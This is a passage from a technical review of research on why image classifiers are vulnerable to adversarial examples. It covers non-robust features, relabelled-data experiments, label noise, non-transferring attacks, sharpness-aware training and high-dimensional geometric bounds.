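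The cyclically relabelled set also bears on premise 2, because it gave the new network an easy alternative to using the faint patterns. The network could have learned to call things that look like cats "deer", a rule that works perfectly on the training set but fails on every ordinary test image. To see which it had learned, Ilyas and colleagues scored it on test images with labels shifted in the same way as the training labels. It matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, compared with 43.7% for the correct ones, so it had relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible objects.

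When they made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. The new network matched the correct labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. Perturbations of the same size no longer carried enough predictive information to outweigh the visible object. The effect therefore depends on which features the attacked network uses, and adding small perturbations and changing labels does not generally produce it.

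None of this shows that the patterns are shortcuts, in the sense that they fail when conditions change. Ilyas and colleagues tested the two networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images with a slightly different distribution. The network trained with random relabelling scored 55% and the one trained with cyclic relabelling scored 44%, so the patterns remained predictive under at least this mild change.

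### Why wrong labels can teach the right categories

A calculation shows how a classifier can learn the correct rule from labels that are all wrong. In the earlier example, two classes differ in two Gaussian measurements, with averages of ±1 and ±0.02 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.005, and the most accurate rule is s = 4x₁ + 800x₂.

An attacker shifts x₂ by 0.03 towards the opposite class, leaves x₁ unchanged, and then swaps all the labels. The inputs now labelled positive came from the negative class, so they average −1 on x₁ and −0.02 + 0.03 = +0.01 on x₂. Dividing each mean by that feature's variance gives the best rule for the new labels, s = −4x₁ + 400x₂.

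This rule has the wrong sign for x₁ but the right sign for x₂. A typical unmodified member of the positive class scores −4 + 8 = 4, and scores within the class have a standard deviation of about 2.8. The rule classifies about 92% of unmodified inputs correctly, even though every label it learned from was wrong. With a shift of less than 0.025, it would have done worse than guessing, because the perturbation would have been too weak to outweigh the misleading robust feature.

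For random labels, the reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier with weights w. Training by gradient descent from zero builds w out of the training images, adding multiples of those in one class and subtracting multiples of those in the other. An ℓ2 attack towards the target label t, which is +1 or −1, adds the perturbation

δ = ε · t · w / ‖w‖

The perturbation is therefore a weighted combination of training images. If we multiply each perturbed image by its new label and average over the dataset, the original images cancel out because their labels are random, leaving ε · w / ‖w‖. The only consistent difference between the two new classes is the direction that the first classifier used, so a second classifier will learn that direction. The second classifier will then work on ordinary images to the extent that the first one did.

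Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, developed a theory for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the training inputs are mutually orthogonal (roughly, that no two resemble each other). In this setting, even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a new network trained on them to generalise. Under further mild conditions, the new network's decision boundary matches that of a network trained on the ordinary data, except in certain regions. Real photographs of the same category do resemble one another, so the theory explains a mechanism but does not predict the accuracies in the experiments.

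### Shared features and transfer

Predictive patterns in the data would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one should also affect the other. In the task by Tsipras and colleagues, for example, any standard classifier trained on fresh samples relies on the weak features, so the same shift defeats every such classifier.

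Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five architectures. They trained each on the cyclically relabelled set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. A high score on ordinary test images meant the architecture readily learned the features the ResNet-50 used. They then trained the same architectures on the original data and measured how often the resulting models misclassified the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The architectures that had learned more from the perturbations also misclassified these examples more often, and the same held for targeted attacks.

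Five architectures are a small sample, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could produce both results. However, networks also fail to learn from the perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer, which fits the pattern. Among other accounts, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to interference between features that share a layer with too few dimensions.

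### Leakage of robust features

The experiment with random labels does not rule out learning from robust features, because a small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly even though it cannot reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can change by at most 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature has no correlation with the new labels. The attack then moves it by up to 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a weak correlation. A network could amplify this correlation and learn a robust feature from it.

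Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much could be learned this way. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify mathematically, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. After training on the randomly relabelled set, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can.

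On the cyclically relabelled set, the same method gave an accuracy of 6.81%, which is below chance. The robust features in this set start out strongly correlated with the wrong label, and the perturbations are too small to change that. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the set partly to rule out leakage, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy originally reported for it. That result is therefore better evidence than the higher headline figure from the other set.

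### Distillation from the attacked network

Another objection is that the result may not depend on the perturbations. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) got a similar result without perturbing any images. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching about 63% accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on just these images, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

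He also trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing and these meaningless labels, recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits. Wallace concludes that both cases are forms of distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs. In his view, the new network could learn from the relabelled images because their labels came from a trained network, and the perturbations were not necessary.

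Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this but deny that it conflicts with their conclusion. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because the picture is green, a new network trained on that label can learn to associate green with frogs. This helps the new network only because ordinary pictures of frogs also tend to be green. Similarly, distillation from adversarial examples could produce a useful classifier only if the perturbations changed features that are useful on ordinary images.

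The clothing experiment is harder to explain this way, since a dress has little in common with an 8. One possibility is that any large set of inputs labelled by a network would reveal how that network works, whatever the inputs contain, but two observations count against this. Earlier researchers could not reconstruct a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, from its predictions on random noise. New networks also learn almost nothing useful from Nakkiran's non-transferring set, even though the attacked network agrees with its labels. What the perturbation contains therefore matters, as well as whether the labels agree with a trained network.

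Wallace's results limit what the experiments can show, because networks can learn from apparently wrong labels even without adversarial examples. Good test accuracy alone therefore does not identify what the new network learned. The argument for premise 4 also depends on the contrast between perturbations a network can learn from and those it can't.

### Features that help only one kind of training

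The experiments above all used supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether features that help only with this kind of training should be called useful. They point out that a meaningless mark added to every training image of one category would also predict the label.

They built robust and non-robust datasets in the way Ilyas and colleagues had, then trained networks on them by four methods. One was ordinary supervised learning. The other three do not use labels:

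- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to different altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

To compare the four, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's learned representations. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the score.

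| Features in the images | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Robust features stayed useful under every method, while non-robust features were useful mainly for supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.307 means an accuracy of at most about 31%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same, but they transferred well between three architectures all trained on labels. In one test, a standard attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on a supervised network's own loss reduced it to 0.78%. A simpler version of the contrastive attack, which only pushed an image's representation away from the original, reduced accuracy to 33.20%. The researchers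 therefore accept that the separation between methods is not absolute.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning cues that work for one training objective but not for others. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" differently, to mean cues that fail when the test images change.

The finding leaves premise 4 largely intact. A feature can be useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense even if a network trained without labels never learns it. Training without labels does less to reinforce a faint pattern that is useful only for separating ten categories. Contrastive learning may even suppress the pattern, because random crops and colour changes can destroy it. Only supervised training picks up these features, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' view that the training objective is one source of shortcuts.

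But the result weakens a stronger interpretation of the experiments, that non-robust features capture something as substantial about an object as its shape. It also shows that the data alone do not determine which fragile features a network learns.

### Why networks trained on robust images remain vulnerable

Li, Wang and colleagues also re-tested the robust dataset with AutoAttack. A supervised network trained on it was only 12.37% accurate under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. When they trained on robust images with the other methods, accuracy under attack fell to as little as 0.23%. They concluded that robust features alone do not make a network robust, and that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

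Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the original CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Networks trained on the randomly relabelled set scored 62.0%, close to the original 63.3%, while those trained on the cyclically relabelled set scored 33.4%, compared with 43.7% originally. The central finding held up, but the cyclic result, which best excludes leakage, was about ten points weaker.

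They also measured how the networks' accuracy changed as the ℓ∞ budget grew:

| Training | Clean images | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At the smaller budget, the robust dataset provides about half the protection of adversarial training. At the larger one, it provides almost none.

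Crawford and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the robust dataset removes non-robust features but leaves networks open to adversarial bugs. They measured whether a perturbation also affects other networks trained in the same way, which would suggest that it changes patterns in the data. At a perturbation size of 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the network trained on robust images looked like bugs, even by the loosest of their three thresholds. Most seemed to exploit non-robust features, which the dataset was supposed to have removed.

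To check whether the network trained on robust images had learned robust features, the researchers used it as the filter for another dataset. If it had, the new images should have resembled the objects in their labels, as those in the robust dataset do. Instead, they mostly looked like their random starting images, as in the non-robust dataset.

Crawford and colleagues attribute this to how features are built. Earlier work suggests that a robust feature can be a combination of many useful non-robust ones. An image that contains the robust feature then also contains the non-robust ones, and standard training can rely on those separately. Adversarial training prevents this by penalising the network whenever a perturbation changes its answer, but a fixed set of images does not impose that penalty. On this view, the remaining vulnerability comes from an imperfect attempt to build robustness into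 a dataset and is not evidence of a separate weakness.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that training on the same robust images can produce networks with quite different degrees of robustness, which fits this account. They varied only the random alterations applied during training. Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack was 8.24% with no alterations and 20.76% with flips, crops and colour changes.

If Crawford and colleagues are right, the construction of the robust dataset did not separate robust features from non-robust ones, as was assumed. The dataset still shows that changing the images can change how vulnerable a network is, but not how much vulnerability would remain without non-robust features. The cyclically relabelled set does not depend on that separation. It requires only that learning from the visible object would lead a network to the wrong label, so a network that classifies ordinary images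 correctly must have learned to do so from the perturbations.

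## Adversarial examples that exploit no pattern in the data

The experiments with relabelled images show that ordinary attacks change patterns that also help to classify unmodified photographs, but not that every attack must do so. If some adversarial examples exploit only the flaws of one trained network, shortcuts are not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability, and premise 5 is false.

### An attack that fools only one network

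PGD follows the gradient towards the target category, and part of that gradient may reflect real features of the category. Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a classifier label a picture of a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the attack may make the picture slightly bluer.

To avoid adding such features, he gave the attack a second goal, which is that other networks trained for the same task should still recognise the dog. The attack looks for a perturbed image x that minimises

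L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the attacked network, t is the target label, y is the correct label and the fᵢ are the other networks. Making the picture bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, because the other networks also associate blue with planes.

Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack also used ten other ResNet-18s, trained from different random starting weights. He then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack.

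| Budget | Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

His attack works almost as well as PGD on the network it targets, but almost never works on another network. He then repeated the experiment with cyclically relabelled images, using perturbations from each attack. The table shows how often the resulting networks predicted the correct labels and the shifted labels for ordinary test images.

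| Budget | Attack used for the training images | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |

An accuracy of 2.5% is well below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to judge by the visible object, which leads to the wrong label on almost every ordinary image. The perturbations might still have contained useful patterns that the network didn't learn because it had an easier rule. Crawford and colleagues largely ruled this out by repeating the test with random labels, which the visible object does not help predict. Accuracy was 11.3%, about the same as guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD.

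Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only source of adversarial examples, but they rejected the idea that PGD adds such features only as a minor side effect. They argued that if it did, a network trained on the cyclically relabelled images would still rely mainly on the visible objects, whereas theirs relied more on the perturbations. Nakkiran's PGD results support this less clearly, since his ℓ∞ network matched the shifted labels more often than the correct ones. But the visible objects were associated with the shifted labels during training, so the network could hardly have reached 23.7% accuracy on the correct labels without learning something useful from the perturbations.

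### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs exist in a network trained on photographs, but not where they come from. His second example isolates one source. The task is to tell white squares from black ones, and the images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10:

1. Pick a label y, either +1 (white) or −1 (black), with equal probability.
2. Pick a colour c. It equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise, so one label in ten is wrong.
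3. Set every value in the image to c plus a random number between −0.1 and 0.1.

A very robust classifier for this task adds up all the values and answers "white" if the total is positive. Every value in a white image is at least 0.9, so an attacker who can change each one by less than 0.9 cannot make any of them negative, and the total stays positive.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. Perturbations of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Black and white pixels differ by 2 in the units used here, so 0.01 is little more than one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

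This happens because about 1,000 training images have the wrong label. A network that classifies by colour alone would get them all wrong and match only 90% of the training labels. To reach 99.9%, the network has to assign different labels to white images that differ only in their random pixel noise. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each pixel value, so once the network has fitted a single white image labelled "black", every other white image is within 0.2 of an input that it classifies as black.

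That argument proves that the network is vulnerable to changes of 0.2, but it failed at changes a twentieth of that size. This is likely because recognising individual images by their noise means adding up faint differences across thousands of values, and an attacker can shift all of those values at once. Nakkiran similarly explains that the network can fit the wrong labels only if its output changes steeply with its input.

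The order of events during training supports this account. After one pass through the data, the network had learned the colour rule and was robust. It became vulnerable only as it went on to fit the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues note that standard networks trained on the squares stay robust if either label noise or overfitting is absent.

The pixel noise is unrelated to the label of a new image, so it is neither a shortcut nor a predictive pattern that an attacker could reverse. The squares are therefore a counterexample to premise 5, but they do not show how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers has the same origin.

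### Label errors in real datasets

Standard datasets also contain wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found some in both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To study the effect of wrong labels, they made thousands of copies of one image of a 0 and one of a 1, added random noise to each copy, and flipped some of the labels. With enough pixel noise, networks could fit the wrong labels. In some cases they still made almost no errors on clean test images but many more under attack. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images from the opposite class, as the explanation for the squares predicts.

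Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general version of the result. Suppose that each training label is wrong with probability η and that a classifier fits all of them. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover every possible input. If the number of training images is at least

(8N / η) × log(2N / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least a quarter of inputs have an adversarial example within distance ρ. With that many images, a mislabelled one is close to a large share of all inputs. The theorem holds for every kind of classifier and for any distribution confined to a bounded region.

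However, the theorem applies only with far more data than anyone has. For MNIST with ρ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it would take about 10⁷⁸⁴ images, yet label noise already makes networks more vulnerable with 50,000. They also prove that the requirement cannot be relaxed for classifiers in general. Neural networks must therefore fit wrong labels in a way that makes many more inputs vulnerable than fitting those labels requires.

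Real label errors also seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them. Even with the original labels, standard CIFAR-10 networks misclassify almost every image when attacked at the usual budgets, so label errors probably explain only a small part of their vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

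Bugs can also arise without label errors. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied data that vary in only some of the possible directions. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to a first-layer neuron's weights. The weights therefore keep their random starting values in directions where the inputs never vary, so the network still responds to changes in those directions.

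They prove that, with high probability, the part of the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

where ℓ of the d input directions are unused and k of the m neurons respond to the image. If both fractions are one half, this is about 0.35 regardless of the number of pixels. The length of a typical image grows with √d, so for large images a comparatively small perturbation can change the answer. The same perturbation works on many inputs, and it cannot reverse a pattern in the data because the data contain none in that direction.

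Smaller starting weights, or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights, reduce the problem. The proof covers only two-layer networks and requires many more unused directions than neurons. Photographs only roughly fit its assumption that the data do not vary in the unused directions. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary somewhat in the others.

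### How many adversarial examples are bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often ordinary PGD produces bugs. Their method builds on Nakkiran's finding that a new network learns nothing useful from perturbations that fail to transfer. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random seeds, which set the starting weights. They averaged the four networks' probabilities for each category and compared the averages for the original image with those for its adversarial version.

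The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical. The score for an adversarial example is

JS(ensemble's output on the original, ensemble's output on the adversarial version) / ρ

where ρ is the average JS distance between clean images from the original category and clean images from the category the attack produced. A score of 1 means that the ensemble's output changed as much as it would between, say, a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means that the ensemble barely reacted, so the perturbation probably exploits a bug in the attacked network.

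No natural boundary separates the two kinds, so Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful attacks that score below each of three thresholds. These are the results for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| ℓ∞ budget | Score below 0.10 | Score below 0.05 | Score below 0.01 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 51.4% | 23.1% | 66.5% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
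| 5/255 | 14.5% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

By the loosest threshold, most successful attacks look like bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none do at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Premise 4 therefore holds up well for standard attacks at 8/255, if the measure is sound.

These percentages cover only successful attacks, which are much rarer at 1/255. As a share of all test images, bugs rise from about a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, then fall to about a seventh at 5/255.

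Bugs remain at larger budgets despite the decline in the table. Any perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at the larger budget. PGD keeps increasing the target's probability after the label has changed, and with a larger budget it also changes features that other networks use. The table therefore describes only what PGD finds, and a network that no longer relied on non-robust features could still be attacked through its bugs.

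Adversarially trained networks behave similarly at larger budgets. For one such network, 36.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a budget of 8/255, but only 3.5% did at 32/255.

### Random alterations and sharpness

Crawford and colleagues also found that altering the images affects the two kinds of adversarial example differently. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the images and varied their colours, which encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. They then applied the same alterations to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. Of the ordinary PGD examples, 95.1% kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label.

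This suggests that bugs occupy small, isolated regions around an image. Plots of the loss near a few examples also support this, since the loss rose steeply around a bug but changed more gently around an ordinary image or an adversarial example that transferred.

The researchers therefore tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that favours weights for which small changes do not raise the loss much. It solves

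min over w of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖v‖ < r of L(w + v, x, y) ]

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the perturbation v changes the network's weights w instead of the image. The number r limits the size of v.

With SAM, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. Accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. The effect was stronger on a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, where the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

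SAM appears to remove many bugs while leaving the features as fragile as before, which is evidence that the two weaknesses are at least partly separate. Earlier work had suggested that SAM helps because it leads networks to learn more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation needed to fool each network when the attack followed the ensemble's gradient and so had to change features the networks shared. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.013 (a little over 3/255) for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarial training.

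### Does transfer between seeds identify a feature of the data?

All of these shares depend on Crawford and colleagues' assumption that an attack that transfers must have changed a feature of the data, and that one that does not transfer must have exploited something else. This goes further than Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that attacks on non-robust features tend to transfer.

Their two checks, learning from relabelled images and random alterations, support this only for extreme cases, because the non-transferring examples in both came from Nakkiran's method, which is designed to find bugs. A more direct check would relabel the low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD finds at 1/255 and test whether a new network can learn from them. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum.

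The measure could count too many attacks as bugs. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attack that reverses a perfectly predictive pattern but does not transfer. The researchers altered two central pixels in images of handwritten threes and sevens so that the pixels had opposite signs in every three and the same sign in every seven. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic one can, because the product of the two values gives the label. Attacks on the quadratic classifier changed these pixels and had no effect on the linear one. Networks that differ only in their random seed are much more alike than these two classifiers, but they could still learn different faint patterns.

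The thresholds are also strict. Suppose there are only two categories and the ensemble is 99% confident about clean images. A score of 0.10 then means confidence has fallen to about 95%, and a fall to 80% would score about 0.30. But when a network is this confident, its probabilities change little even when the underlying logits change a lot. The fall from 99% to 95% removes about a third of the gap between the two categories' logits. A small perturbation could therefore weaken a real feature considerably and still count as a bug. This is most likely at the smallest perturbation budgets, where the reported share of bugs is highest.

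Other errors would make the measure undercount bugs. Networks with different seeds share an architecture and a training method as well as a dataset, so they may also share flaws. This would fit the poor transfer that Li, Wang and colleagues found between networks trained with different objectives. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows in small artificial networks that transfer can also come from similar interference between features. An ensemble that varied the architecture and the training objective would help separate these possibilities.

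Crawford and colleagues justify the assumption partly with evidence that networks trained from different random seeds learn similar decision boundaries. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) measured how often two networks trained this way agree on blends of three real images. Two ResNet-18s agreed on about 84% of the blends, but two vision transformers agreed on only about 75%. Blends of real images may also be a poor guide to adversarial examples, because adversarial perturbations often change images in directions where real images hardly vary.

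In the same study, SAM raised agreement between ResNet-18s from 84% to 87%, which complicates the result for SAM. If SAM makes networks more alike, attacks will transfer more often and fewer will count as bugs, even if each network has as many flaws as before. Greater similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy under attack at 1/255 also rose by more than 12 percentage points while the shared features became no harder to change.

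## Other proposed causes

Besides shortcuts, wrong labels and unused input directions, proposed causes of adversarial examples include the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the kind of network that gradient descent tends to find, and the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. Any of these causes would compete with the shortcut account if it produces vulnerability without any fragile cue in the data. It may instead complement that account by explaining why networks come to rely on fragile cues, or why such a small change can reverse them.

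### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with no textures or backgrounds to exploit. The network classifies points in 500-dimensional space by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million such points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then ran a version of PGD that moves only along the sphere, so the correct answer never changes. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

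Rare errors can lie close to almost every point because of the way a high-dimensional sphere spreads its surface. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong:

1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about √(1/500) ≈ 0.045 from zero.
2. The isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a region grows as its boundary moves outwards, shows which arrangement keeps the errors farthest from other points. It is a cap, which contains every point whose coordinate in some direction exceeds a threshold.
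3. Coordinates roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.045. The top 1% therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations from zero, at about 0.10.
4. A typical point has a coordinate near zero in that direction, so a move of about 0.10 takes it into the cap.

Any other arrangement would put the errors closer on average. For a classifier with accuracy p in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of

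Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Higher accuracy helps surprisingly little. Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in 10 million raises the distance only from about 0.10 to 0.23. Three network designs came close to this limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

This argument doesn't explain why the errors occur. To find out, Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that is perfectly accurate only if all 500 values in its decision rule fall within a certain range. With unlimited training data, the network found a perfect solution. With a million examples, more than 300 of the values fell outside the range, but the network made no errors on 20 million random points because the values that were too high offset those that were too low. In 2,000 dimensions, a classifier of this kind could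 ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

A rule that ignores most of the coordinates fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, since it would fail on points that lie mainly along the ignored coordinates. In that case, the shortcut causes the rare errors, and the geometry places them close to correctly classified points. But errors from any other source, such as overfitting to wrong labels, would be just as close.

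Adversarial examples are not inevitable on this task either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above √2 (about 1.41). Random points on the inner sphere are almost all about √2 apart, so they form one connected group, while those on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and stay isolated. The resulting classifier is nearly perfect, even under attack, and needs only a modest amount of data.

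### Limits that apply to every classifier

Some theorems go further and guarantee adversarial examples for any classifier, however it was trained. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved one for images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take a category to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that category is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

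1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the category is. It is the category's highest density divided by the density of an even spread over all possible images. For an evenly spread category, U = 1, and more than 99.9% of images are vulnerable at ε = 1.

Real categories are very different from that. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were confined to half its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would give no guarantee for ε below about 18. By comparison, two images of random noise are typically about 23 apart, and the usual limit on a perturbation is 0.5. Photographs are probably much more concentrated than in this example, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

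The theorem therefore does not explain why standard networks fail at the usual budgets. The best defended CIFAR-10 networks classify most images correctly at those budgets, so the data cannot make the total failure of standard networks unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to that set was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

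Shafahi and colleagues also showed that the number of pixels does not matter in itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. If the perturbation budget grows in proportion to the images' width, the best achievable robustness stays the same. Standard networks still became easier to fool on the larger images, which the researchers attribute to weak training. CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable than networks trained on enlarged digits with about the same number of values, even after adversarial training. The researchers suggest that more varied categories are fundamentally harder to defend, but conclude that nobody can calculate the limit on robustness for real photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) leaves open whether natural images meet the assumptions of such theorems.

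*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes a version of the argument that avoids assumptions about photographs by applying an isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian noise. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 150,528 values in a photograph, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The noise has a typical length of about 39, but at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an image the classifier gets wrong. Mistakes under heavy random noise imply adversarial examples close to most noisy copies, whatever caused the mistakes. The result does not directly bound the distance from the clean photograph to an error.

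### The size of the regions that networks assign to a category

A more recent geometric explanation concerns trained networks rather than all possible classifiers. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%.

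For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a category varied in only about 10 by the same measure. A region that fills nearly all the space passes close to every image, so a small step from a picture of a dog can reach the "cat" region. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. The regions were also huge in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, even when the caption was a meaningless string of letters.

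The measure partly depends on the vulnerability it is meant to explain. If a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", the sample is still mostly noise, and noise varies in every dimension. The result would also be expected if networks relied on non-robust features. A network that recognises cats by a faint pattern will classify any image containing that pattern as a cat, even if the rest is noise. The geometry may therefore be a consequence of relying on such features rather than a separate cause of vulnerability.

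### Errors within the training distribution

If shortcuts fail only when conditions change, they should not explain failures under familiar conditions. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) looked for such failures in computer-generated images of objects. The researchers controlled the camera and lighting, so they knew exactly which conditions the training data covered. They started from a correctly classified image and searched nearby camera and lighting settings within the range covered by the training data.

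They found a misclassified image in over 71% of cases by changing the camera position by an average of only 1.83%, and in 42% of cases by changing the lighting by an average of 6.52%. They interpret this as support for theories in which the data lie close to the true boundaries between categories.

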